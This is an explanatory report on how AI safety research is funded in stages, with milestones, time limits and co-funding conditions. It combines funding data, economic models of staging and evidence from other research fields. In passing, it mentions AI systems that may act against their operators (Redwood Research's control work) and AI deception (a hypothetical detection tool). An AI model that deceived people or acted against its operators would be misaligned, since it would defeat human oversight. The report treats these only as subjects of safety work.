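# Staged and conditional funding of safety research at AI developers

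## What conditional funding is and who pays for safety research

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs.

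Conditional funding is money that a funder pays only if something happens, only for a fixed period, or only in return for some say over the recipient. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do). AI developers are the organisations that build advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do some of this research with their own staff, and universities, government institutes and independent non-profits do the rest. All of them need money for salaries and compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models), and whoever funds them has to decide periodically whether to continue.

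### Four kinds of condition

Some funders split the money they promise into separate payments, called tranches, and tie each one to a milestone, which is a result or event that both sides agree on beforehand. The point at which the funder decides whether to continue, change or stop the programme is called a stage gate. A milestone need not be a scientific finding. Resolution's milestones, for example, concern staff and compute. The danger is that funders may stop good projects that start slowly. The miss rate is the share of projects worth continuing that fail an early milestone. A funder will rarely know its own miss rate, because it can't see how the projects it stopped would have turned out.

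Safety research grants usually seem to have time limits. In its 2024 *Request for proposals* for AI governance work, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes first grants that typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year. The funder considers renewal once it has more evidence, and may add a "top up" before the first grant ends if early results are clearly good. Its newer and much larger grants also have end dates. Examples in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may act against their operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress.

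The decision whether to renew a fixed-term grant is also a stage gate, usually with looser criteria than a milestone. The grant is formally less demanding because it doesn't require any particular result, but a team in its last six months has to guess what will persuade the funder to renew, whereas a team with a milestone knows what will release the next payment.

A funder can also set a co-funding requirement, under which the recipient must raise a stated share from other funders. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, reports in its running digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), that the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint grantmaking scheme, on condition that $10 million came from others. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grantees that themselves want only a minority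 of their income from any single source. For them, a dollar from a new donor makes room for roughly another dollar from the main one, even without a formal match.

A sustainability target goes further than co-funding because the programme must find lasting income to replace the original funder's. That income may come from other donors or from customers. Relying on customers risks mission drift, in which an organisation's work gradually moves away from its stated purpose, often towards whatever brings in money. In its call for founders of new safety organisations, Coefficient Giving warned that even in a for-profit company, revenue may not track the impact the founder wants.

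Finally, a funder can get rights in return for its money, such as a board seat, a vote, or a veto over certain decisions. These rights remain in force after the last payment, while other conditions, such as milestones, end dates and income requirements, give the funder power only over money it has not yet paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Manifund notes that an earlier payment had already gone out, so only the remainder could be withheld.

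### Who pays, and what each payer can withhold

A developer pays for its own safety team out of its general budget. It can quickly withhold staff positions and compute, because an internal team does not normally have a grant agreement to enforce. A promise to such a team is therefore about as reliable as management's willingness to keep it. Cuts to the internal budget affect the company's own researchers and do not directly reduce funding for outside groups.

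Philanthropies pay mostly for work outside the developers. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortune from Facebook and give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving can refuse to renew a grant or release a later tranche, and an organisation that depends on it may then have to close. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though it hopes to raise larger sums later from a mix of sources. FAR.AI, another independent research organisation, is less dependent on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters. These philanthropies have little leverage over a large developer, because it hardly needs their money.

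Governments fund safety research through research agencies and their own institutes, and the main thing they can withhold is the next grant to a university or research group. The American programme AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million for one year, according to Manifund. Governments have much more power over developers through law and procurement, and research grants add little to it.

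Investors can decline to join the next funding round, or join only on certain conditions. Withholding money this way affects the whole company, including its safety team. The threat is also weaker when a company already has large cash reserves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share listing, points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A large investment also does not necessarily bring votes. Google and Amazon get a class of shares without voting rights, a trust with no financial stake elects directors who will make up most of the board, and a single share under the founders' control carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters.

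Pooled industry funds collect money from several developers, often alongside philanthropies or governments, and a separate body chooses the projects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one such fund, the AI Safety Fund, which four developers and several philanthropies set up in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Alignment Project, a British government fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI and Microsoft, similarly mixes public and private money, according to Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A contributor can decline to add more money to a pooled fund, but it has in principle given up the power to stop an individual project. OpenAI said this was true of its own contribution, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits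 $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

Some companies give compute directly to outside researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service, to people who study the safety of models with publicly available weights. Such credits are inherently restricted, because researchers cannot use them to pay salaries or spend them at a competitor.

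### How outside money reaches a developer

An outside funder has four ways to get safety work done inside a developer, and they differ considerably in how much control the funder keeps.

General support is money the recipient may spend on any part of its work. A developer could use it to build models as well as to make them safe. Open Philanthropy's governance call did not offer general support to for-profit developers. It allowed such support only for American charities, their foreign equivalents and 501(c)(4) organisations, which are American non-profits that may lobby more freely than charities.

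A restricted grant may be spent only on a named purpose. Under the same terms, Open Philanthropy would consider restricted grants to projects housed within for-profit companies, but it expected them to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons" and would pay nothing until it had finished its legal checks. The programme was still taking applications in January 2026 under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving, according to the deadline on its *Request for Proposals*.

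A restricted grant changes what a developer does only if the developer would otherwise have done less of the work or none of it. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $2 million on an interpretability project and a foundation gives it $2 million for that project. The developer can do the project with the foundation's money and spend its own $2 million on anything else, and its accounts will show full compliance. An outsider who cannot see the developer's internal budget has no good way to tell whether the grant paid for work that would have happened anyway.

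Donors can also give to a non-profit affiliated with the developer. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, now also funds outside work.

Buying equity makes the funder a part-owner. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Equity can carry lasting rights, but it also gives a safety funder a financial interest in the company's success. That is awkward if the funder also pays for research or policy work that might slow the company down. Moskovitz and Tuna moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly for that reason. Coefficient Giving has since gone further with its own investments in AI and biosecurity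 companies. By default, it now passes the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This removes the financial interest and presumably any influence the shares carried, unless a separate agreement preserves that influence.

These routes are used much less than grants to outsiders. Most published conditional grants went to independent organisations, such as Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, so there is little evidence about how conditions work when applied to a developer's own safety team.

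### How much money there is

Manifund's estimates as of 1 November 2026 give a rough idea of outside funding. Many are best guesses from public information, and they cover policy work and training as well as research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
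| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including smaller funders, Manifund's list totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though these totals count money twice when one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives a lower figure for its own 2025 funding than Manifund does: $351 million for technical safety, security and field building, up from $168 million in 2024. Less than half of that went to technical safety research alone. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts that part at $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before.

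Further growth in safety funding may depend on whether Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects that if they do, AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) concluded that outside scrutiny of AI developers would then depend on the developers' own share prices, and a crash would shrink the budget for it. This concerns future funding more than present funding, since Coefficient Giving's money still comes mainly from the Facebook fortune.

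Developers spend far more than outside funders give to safety research. Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That is about 22 times all the outside safety funding on Manifund's list for the same year. The company spent another $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, everything outside funders expect to give in 2026 would cover five or six weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs.

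These figures cover the whole company and do not show what Anthropic spends on safety. Developers publish little about their internal safety budgets, so outsiders rely on proxies. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing and judged that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, an analysis from January 2026, counted publications instead, and opened with a warning that the count's connection to what it was meant to measure was dubious. The warning is fair, because a company can do a great deal of safety work that it never publishes, and a small team can publish a lot.

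## Why a funder would pay in stages

A funder that holds back most of a project's money can stop if the early results are disappointing, which it couldn't do if it had paid everything at the start. Economists call this an option to stop, and simple arithmetic shows when it is valuable. Staging also changes how researchers behave, and theory predicts several different effects.

### The option to stop

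Suppose a project needs $1 million for a first stage and $9 million for a second. It has a 10 per cent chance of success, the funder values success at $150 million, and an unfinished project is worth nothing. If the funder commits the full $10 million at the start, its expected benefit is $15 million (10 per cent of $150 million), for an average net gain of $5 million.

Suppose the first stage shows for certain whether the project will succeed. The funder always pays the first $1 million, but it pays the other $9 million only one time in ten. Its expected cost falls to $1.9 million, and its expected gain rises to $13.1 million.

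Nine times out of ten, this funder spends $1 million and gets nothing in return. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* that calling such money wasted is a mistake, because the chance to stop is what made the project worth starting. They were asking whether the American government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal, and they objected to treating the choice as a crash programme or nothing. In their two-stage example, the stages cost K₁ and K₂ and the expected reward is R. A funder that must commit in full should start only if R is greater than K₁ + K₂. If the first stage is equally likely to raise or lower the expected reward by σ, a funder that will stop after bad news should start whenever R + σ is greater than 2K₁ + K₂. K₁ is doubled because only half the projects that start will continue.

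A project can therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth a first payment. For coal, Weitzman and colleagues calculated that the government should begin paying even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. In the example above, if the chance of success is only 5 per cent, full commitment loses $2.5 million on average, while staging with a perfect test gains about $6 million.

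*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) sets out the general theory of funding in stages. The option to stop is worth most when the final benefit is very uncertain and the early stages are cheap and informative, as with a seismic test before drilling for oil. In the paper's main model, a funder can be right to continue a project whose expected final benefit is slightly below zero if the standard deviation of that benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected remaining cost. The funder is paying for the chance that later stages will reveal a higher benefit, and would never finish the project if the expected benefit were still below zero at the end.

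Safety research seems to fit this description fairly well, since its value is very uncertain and a pilot usually costs much less than a full programme. But Roberts and Weitzman derived their result by assuming that uncertainty shrinks in step with the money still to be spent. If most of the information arrives late, the funder learns little from the first few payments, and the case for starting on a trial basis is weaker. Funders probably don't need many possible stopping points. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four come close, for practical purposes, to continuous review.

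### When the milestone is wrong

With any real milestone, some bad projects will pass and some good ones will fail. Suppose there are 100 projects like the one above, of which 10 would succeed if completed, and 10 per cent of the bad ones pass.

| Arrangement | Good projects completed | Bad projects completed | Average gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 10 | 90 | $5 million |
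| Staging, perfect test | 10 | 0 | $13.1 million |
| Staging, 40% miss rate | 6 | 9 | $6.65 million |
| Staging, 80% miss rate | 2 | 9 | $1.01 million |

Staging still does better than full commitment at a miss rate of 40 per cent, but it does much worse at 80 per cent, because the funder then drops eight of the ten projects that would have succeeded in order to avoid paying for bad ones.

Staging breaks even when the savings from stopping bad projects equal the losses from stopping good ones. Bad projects make up 90 per cent of the total, 90 per cent of them fail the milestone, and stopping each one saves $9 million, so the average saving is 0.9 × 0.9 × 9, or $7.29 million per project. A good project that fails the milestone would have cost another $9 million and produced $150 million, so stopping it loses $141 million. Good projects make up 10 per cent of the total, so the average loss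 per project is $14.1 million times the miss rate, which is the share of good projects that fail. The savings and losses are equal when the miss rate is 7.29 ÷ 14.1, or about 52 per cent. The cost of the first stage doesn't affect the comparison, because the funder pays it either way.

Fifty-two per cent is also the miss rate above which a project that has failed its milestone is worth continuing. At a miss rate of 80 per cent, 89 of the 100 projects fail, and eight of those 89 are good. A failed project then has a 9 per cent chance of success, which is worth about $13.5 million, and the funder has only $9 million left to pay. A funder that knew this would continue despite the failed milestone. So the option to stop cannot, in itself, make a well-informed funder worse off. Staging can harm the funder if a contract obliges it to stop, or if it overestimates how reliable its milestone is. Overestimating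 is easy, since funders rarely know their own miss rate.

This matters most for research whose value shows late. After a year, a slow project that will succeed may look much like one that will fail, so an early milestone will have a high miss rate for slow work. Suppose half of a funder's projects show their value early, with a miss rate of 20 per cent, and half show it late, with a miss rate of 80 per cent. Staging every project would gain an average of $5.24 million per project, slightly more than committing in full to every project. Staging only the early kind and committing in full to the late kind would gain about $7.24 million per project. A funder that staged everything could still look at its overall results and conclude that its milestones work.

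The funder could also hold the review later. Suppose it waits until it has spent $5 million on a slow project, and the miss rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent as a result. Its average gain is then $6.15 million, more than with either the early review or full commitment. A later review saves less money on each bad project, but a better test may be worth the smaller saving.

### Money the funder cannot follow

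So far we have assumed that researchers do the same work however the funder pays them. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) drops that assumption. In its model, an investor pays for a project that may be good or may have no chance of success, and cannot see whether the entrepreneur spends the money on it. A good project has some chance of succeeding in each period in which the entrepreneur does the work, so every period without success makes the investor more pessimistic.

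An entrepreneur who secretly diverts the money instead of working keeps it and can still do the work next period at the investor's expense. Suppose both sides start out believing that the project has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and a good project has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period it is worked on. After one period without success, the investor assumes the work was done and lowers its estimate to 44 per cent. The entrepreneur knows it wasn't, and still puts the chance at 50 per cent. Longer guaranteed funding makes it more attractive to put the work off.

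A milestone reduces this temptation because the entrepreneur has to produce something before the next payment. Bergemann and Hege concluded that staging works best when the two sides can write a contract based on intermediate results. Without such results, they found that staged and up-front payment work equally well, because the entrepreneur's share of the eventual profit is already a reason to do the work. Safety researchers on a grant usually have no profit to share, so a funder worried about misuse probably has to rely more on milestones or on watching the work directly.

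Outright theft is presumably rare in safety research, but the model applies equally when the funder cannot see how much effort goes into the work. For example, a developer might put a grant-funded researcher on product work for a few months and report slow progress on the safety project.

Bergemann and Hege also distinguished staging from short-term refinancing, where the two sides renegotiate each period and the investor must break even every time. The expected payoff in each period then has to cover the investor's outlay plus an equal sum for the entrepreneur, who could otherwise have kept the money. Funding therefore stops when the chance that the project is good is still twice the level at which stopping would make sense. A long-term agreement prevents some of this early stopping, because gains from the early periods can pay for the later ones. On this theory, a three-year grant with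 agreed milestones is quite different from three one-year grants, even if the funder reviews the work equally often.

### Work the milestone does not measure

A milestone can keep researchers working but lead them to do the wrong work. Suppose a team is building a tool to detect deception by AI models and is willing to do ten months of work for a fixed grant. It can spend that time running the tool on more models, which the funder can count, or checking whether the tool detects deception, which the funder cannot observe. Suppose also that the project's value is the months spent running the tool multiplied by the months spent checking it, so an unchecked tool is worth nothing.

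With a fixed grant, the team does not mind how it divides its time, so it follows the funder's wishes and spends five months testing models and five months checking. The project is worth 5 × 5 = 25. Now suppose the funder offers a bonus for every model tested. Each month of checking reduces the team's bonus, so it stops checking. Even if the bonus persuades the team to spend twelve months testing, the project is worth 12 × 0 = 0.

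This is a small version of a result that Holmstrom and Milgrom proved in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If an essential task can't be measured and competes for effort with a measurable one, fixed pay is best, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They assumed that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems plausible for researchers who chose safety work because they care about it, but less so for a contractor with other clients.

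The assumption that the tasks compete completely is stronger. When they compete only in part, and risk plays no role, the best bonus for an extra month on the measured task is

bonus = value of that month − (unmeasured months displaced × value of each).

If a month of measured work is worth 3 and displaces half a month of unmeasured work worth 4 a month, the bonus should be 3 − 2 = 1. It should be 3 only if the measured work displaces nothing, and more than 3 if the two tasks help each other.

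A milestone may distort effort more than a bonus per unit of output, because all the remaining money can depend on one measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom used their theory to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward builders for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial construction often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check a building's quality, so the builder has less room to sacrifice it for speed. A funder that sets a deadline for a research result is usually more like the homeowner, who is less able to specify and check quality.

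Their remedy is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and someone else the rest, on fixed pay. A safety funder could similarly buy a dataset or a piece of testing software on milestones and give a fixed grant to the people who study whether the tests are valid. This is harder when the same few people have to do both kinds of work. Researchers may also manipulate the measure itself, which is a separate problem that can arise even when there is only one task.

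### Whether the funder will really stop

A threat to stop funding has no effect on researchers who expect the funder to rescue them. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed how even a funder that cares only about its own return can end up rescuing a poor project. Suppose a project needs $1 million now and another $1 million next year, and will be worth $1.5 million when finished. Nobody should start it, because it costs more than it will be worth. But once the first million is spent, the second buys something worth $1.5 million, so the funder will pay. People with poor projects can foresee this, so they apply.

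Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term the Hungarian economist János Kornai used for state enterprises whose losses the government always covered. Dewatripont and Maskin noted that the problem gets worse if the funder also cares about the benefits to the people it funds, because it then has more reason to rescue a project. A philanthropy that strongly wants to avoid layoffs at a grantee may therefore find it especially hard to make a credible threat to cut off funding.

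"Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies" found that spreading the money among several funders can restore the threat to stop funding a poor project. Suppose the first funder has only $1 million and needs a second to finish the project. The second funder cannot see how carefully the first has supervised the work, and will want a share of the return. The first funder then has less reason to supervise, so the unfinished project is worth less. If its value falls below the $1 million needed to complete it, nobody pays, and people with poor projects stop applying.

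Paying in stages can also deter good projects that are slow. Dewatripont and Maskin added to their model a very valuable two-year project that looks the same as a poor one after the first year. When funders are small and expect unfinished projects to be poor, capable people choose quick projects of moderate value because they don't expect anyone to pay for a second year. This can happen even if nearly all the applicants are capable. With large funders, the same people may choose the slow and valuable projects, and everyone can be better off despite the cost of continuing to fund some poor ones.

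Outside funding for AI safety looks more like the case with a large funder, because Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, can often pay for both stages of a project. On this theory, its threats to stop funding are less believable than a small funder's, but it can better support slow research. A developer's own safety team faces almost the opposite risk, because management can move the team's staff and compute to a product. The team therefore has little reason to count on a rescue.

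Close contact with researchers can also weaken a funder's threat to stop funding. In later work on the financing of innovation, Bergemann and Hege compared investors who can observe how an entrepreneur uses the money with arm's-length investors, who cannot. Arm's-length investors have to leave the entrepreneur a larger reward, but they are in effect committed to stopping at some point. Close investors lack that commitment, and their funding eventually slows. Both sides did better under the arm's-length arrangement.

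By the earlier arithmetic, a funder with an unreliable milestone should be willing to overlook a failure. But if researchers know that it will, the milestone does much less to deter weak projects. A strict rule deters them better but also stops more of the good projects that start badly. The funder has to decide whether it would be worse to fund more weak projects or to stop more good ones.

### Research that has to fail first

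Even a believable threat to stop funding can do harm when the best work is likely to fail at first. Suppose a team can use a familiar method that has a 50 per cent chance of success each year, or try a new one whose yearly chance is equally likely to be 80 per cent or 10 per cent. The new method looks slightly worse, because its chance of success averages 45 per cent. But the team can learn from trying it for a year, then keep it if it succeeds or return to the familiar method if it fails. Over two years, this plan produces 1.05 successes on average, against 1.0 from using the familiar method throughout.

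A funder that wants the most successes should want the team to try the new method. But if second-year funding depends on success in the first year, the team has a 45 per cent chance of keeping its funding with the new method and a 50 per cent chance with the familiar one. A team that mainly wants to stay in business will choose the familiar method.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what pay would get people to explore new methods. His contract pays nothing for success in the first period. It pays for success in the second, and when the new method is especially likely to fail at first, it may even pay for an early failure. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, because an early success may just mean that the person used a familiar method.

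The funder also has to promise this in advance. Manso found that if the new method is sufficiently harder or more unpleasant for the researcher than the familiar one, no series of short-term contracts will get the researcher to try it. This strengthens the case against a string of one-year grants, for a different reason than Bergemann and Hege's.

Manso allowed that a threat to stop funding can be useful. It discourages people from doing nothing, but it also encourages them to use the familiar method. It can be right to stop more projects than would seem efficient after the fact if the main danger is idleness, or to continue more than would seem efficient if the main danger is excessive caution. Idleness may be the bigger worry with researchers who already enjoy trying new ideas. Manso also found that researchers need feedback to explore, because they have to know when to give up on the new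 method. A funder can therefore hold frequent reviews and still guarantee the next payment.

Manso's simple model has two periods and two outcomes, and the funder sees results but not methods. He noted that it might make sense to reward a spectacular early success if one were possible. A funder that can judge which method a team used could also reward the attempt directly, and an expert funder of safety research can often do this to some extent. Field studies and laboratory experiments have since tested parts of the theory.

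Manso also described a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30 per cent. In its first year only 10 per cent of its experiments failed, because the team was still trying to win over the rest of the bank. Even people who are explicitly allowed to fail may avoid risky experiments if they think their future depends on looking successful.

### When staging should beat commitment

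A funder should first ask whether its miss rate is likely to be below the break-even point, which varies widely between projects. Each row below changes one feature of the original example.

| Project | Average gain from full commitment | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5 million | 52% |
| Success is worth $300 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Chance of success is 20% | $20 million | 23% |
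| Stages cost $5 million each | $5 million | 28% |
| Half of bad projects pass | $5 million | 29% |

Staging suits projects that are unlikely to succeed, cheap to start and expensive to finish. It suits projects with a better chance of success or a more valuable result less well, because stopping one by mistake then loses more. This is a drawback for safety funders who value a result highly because they believe it could help prevent a catastrophe.

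When money is scarce and good proposals are plentiful, the break-even miss rate rises from 52 per cent to about 80 per cent. With $100 million, a funder can commit in full to ten projects like the original one and expect one success. If it stages the funding and the miss rate is 80 per cent, the average project costs $1.99 million, so the funder can start about fifty projects and again expect one success. At a 40 per cent miss rate, it can start about 42 and expect two or three. But this works only if the fiftieth proposal is as good as the tenth. If capable teams are scarcer than money, 52 per cent is the better guide.

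The incentive arguments support staging most strongly when the milestone measures most of what the funder wants and the funder would otherwise have little idea whether the team was doing the work. The funder must also be ready to stop paying, and the researchers must believe that it is. Building a set of tests or a computing cluster could meet these conditions, but an open-ended attempt to understand how a model reasons probably would not, at least in its first year or two.

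A funder can guarantee enough money for a team to try something, fail and try again, and make only the money for expansion conditional. Resolution's grant is structured roughly this way. Its conditions on hiring and compute show whether the organisation can use more money, but reveal little about whether its research is good. They therefore do little to help the funder stop bad research, but they are also unlikely to stop good research just because its results come late.

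## What staged funding has done to research in other fields

Most of the direct evidence on how funding conditions affect research comes from five studies. They cover life scientists, energy projects, small technology firms, venture-backed companies and people playing a business game in a laboratory. None covers AI safety. Only the laboratory study assigned the conditions at random. In the others, good results may be partly due to funders offering better terms to more capable people.

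### Secure funding and the threat to stop

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American life scientists funded on very different terms. During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy, appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change topic and was lenient at the first review. Those who lost their appointment got about two more years of money to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually funded a specific project for three to five years, and its reviewers wanted to see solid preliminary results.

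Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH money. They chose prizewinners because HHMI selects outstanding people, which would make a comparison with the average NIH grantee unfair. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their career and publications up to that point, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI investigators. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

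The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Since total output rose by about as much, the share of such papers hardly changed. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to improve, that share should have fallen, so the result is some evidence that the scientists took more risks.

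The main weakness of the study is that HHMI also gives its scientists generous funding and prestige. Azoulay and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of these from the effect of patience. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment that varied only how people were paid. Most of the 379 participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe and price that worked fairly well in the business district. The school was the best location, but a seller who moved there also had to change the recipe and price, so profits could fall at first.

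| Payment | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | People who finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment to anyone it stops | 59% | 65% |

People on the late-profit contract did best because they were paid for late success and lost no money by failing early. The threat of termination removed most of this advantage. People on a fixed wage explored fairly often but less systematically. Only 55 per cent of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent under the late-profit contract. Researchers who care about the answer probably need less financial incentive to keep good records.

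The last two figures in the right-hand column exclude people whose game ended early, who were 18 per cent of the group under the plain threat and 27 per cent of the group with the exit payment. If they are counted as not having finished at the school, the shares fall to about 37 and 47 per cent. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at where people were selling just before the cut-off, the threat still did clear harm, but the benefit of the exit payment was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the threat does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the exit payment helps.

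The harm also depended on the earnings threshold the experimenters chose. People could avoid being stopped by earning 800 units of play money in ten rounds, which they could do without leaving the business district. Ederer and Manso acknowledged that the choice of threshold was crucial to their prediction. A research milestone that a team can reach with a familiar method has the same effect, because it makes the familiar method the safe choice. A milestone that a team could reach only with a new method might encourage exploration, but it would also stop more of the teams that tried and failed.

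The participants played for about an hour, earned $24 on average and had no career at stake, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen with a research grant. A replication that began in 2025 uses the same lemonade-stand game to compare the fixed wage, ordinary performance pay and the late-profit contract, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*. It leaves out the threat of early termination, so it won't test the finding that matters most for staged grants.

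### What happens when funders can stop projects

At ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy technology, programme directors meet each team at least once a quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. They can then change the project's milestones, budget or end date, or stop it, which is the threat that Ederer and Manso simulated. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal records to study these decisions. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) drew on an earlier version of the same work.

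Directors rarely stopped a project. The assessment listed 25 early terminations, but gave the number of completed projects as 234 in one place and 440 in another, so the rate was about 11 or 6 per cent. The lower rate seems more likely, since the agency had ended 18 of its 362 projects, or 5 per cent, by 2014 (Kramer, 2014, *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*).

Directors were much more likely to change the plan. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share whose plans changed is probably higher because the agency's database did not flag changes to existing milestones. When a team missed a target, the director tried to find out why, and might lower, postpone or drop the target. When a team met one easily, the director might make the next one harder. The average award was $2.3 million, and directors added an average of $0.2 million and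 half a year.

A red rating meant that a project had missed a significant milestone and might not recover. About 39 per cent of projects had at least one red quarter, so stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended several times as many projects as the directors did. Of the projects that continued for another quarter after a red rating, 34 per cent had a better rating in that next quarter. If that rate held every quarter, about four in five red projects that continued would have moved out of red at some point within a year.

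Some of these recoveries were probably real, and others may have come from easier milestones, since the person who gave the rating could also change the target. The National Academies noted that testing whether changing milestones improved results would require a control group and a record of why directors made each change. ARPA-E had neither. Nobody knows how many of the 25 terminated projects would have succeeded.

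Goldstein and Kearney found that directors responded more to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. We would expect this if directors were cutting the weaker projects, but also if the cuts disrupted good work, and the comparison can't rule that out.

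The option to stop projects may have made ARPA-E more willing to take risks at the start. Directors did not have to follow the reviewers' ranking, and about half of the projects they funded would have been rejected under a strict ranking by score. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick those on which reviewers disagreed. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found no significant loss in short-term performance from choosing these proposals. In another study, covered in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, start-ups with ARPA-E money patented at twice the rate of comparable clean-energy companies. But that study tested ARPA-E's selection, money and management together, so the power to stop projects may have contributed little.

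Venture capitalists rely on staging much more heavily. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors left less time between rounds in research-intensive industries with few physical assets, where a failed company has little to sell and outsiders find it hard to judge progress. Companies that went public had received more rounds and more money than those that failed, but this is weak evidence that staging helps, because investors keep funding companies that are doing well. The study shows that investors use staging when the theory predicts they would, but it includes no companies that received all their money at the start for comparison.

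*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) gives a rough estimate of how many good ideas repeated review can lose. It followed proposals for internet standards as their authors revised, published or abandoned them. Its statistical model implied that 60 per cent of the proposals were good enough to publish, but that only a third of those survived. A miss rate of two-thirds would exceed the 52 per cent break-even point in the previous section's example. The comparison is loose, because people mostly gave up on their own proposals rather than losing a grant, and the number of good proposals is an estimate from the model. Still, the result suggests that a high miss rate is possible even when experts do the reviewing.

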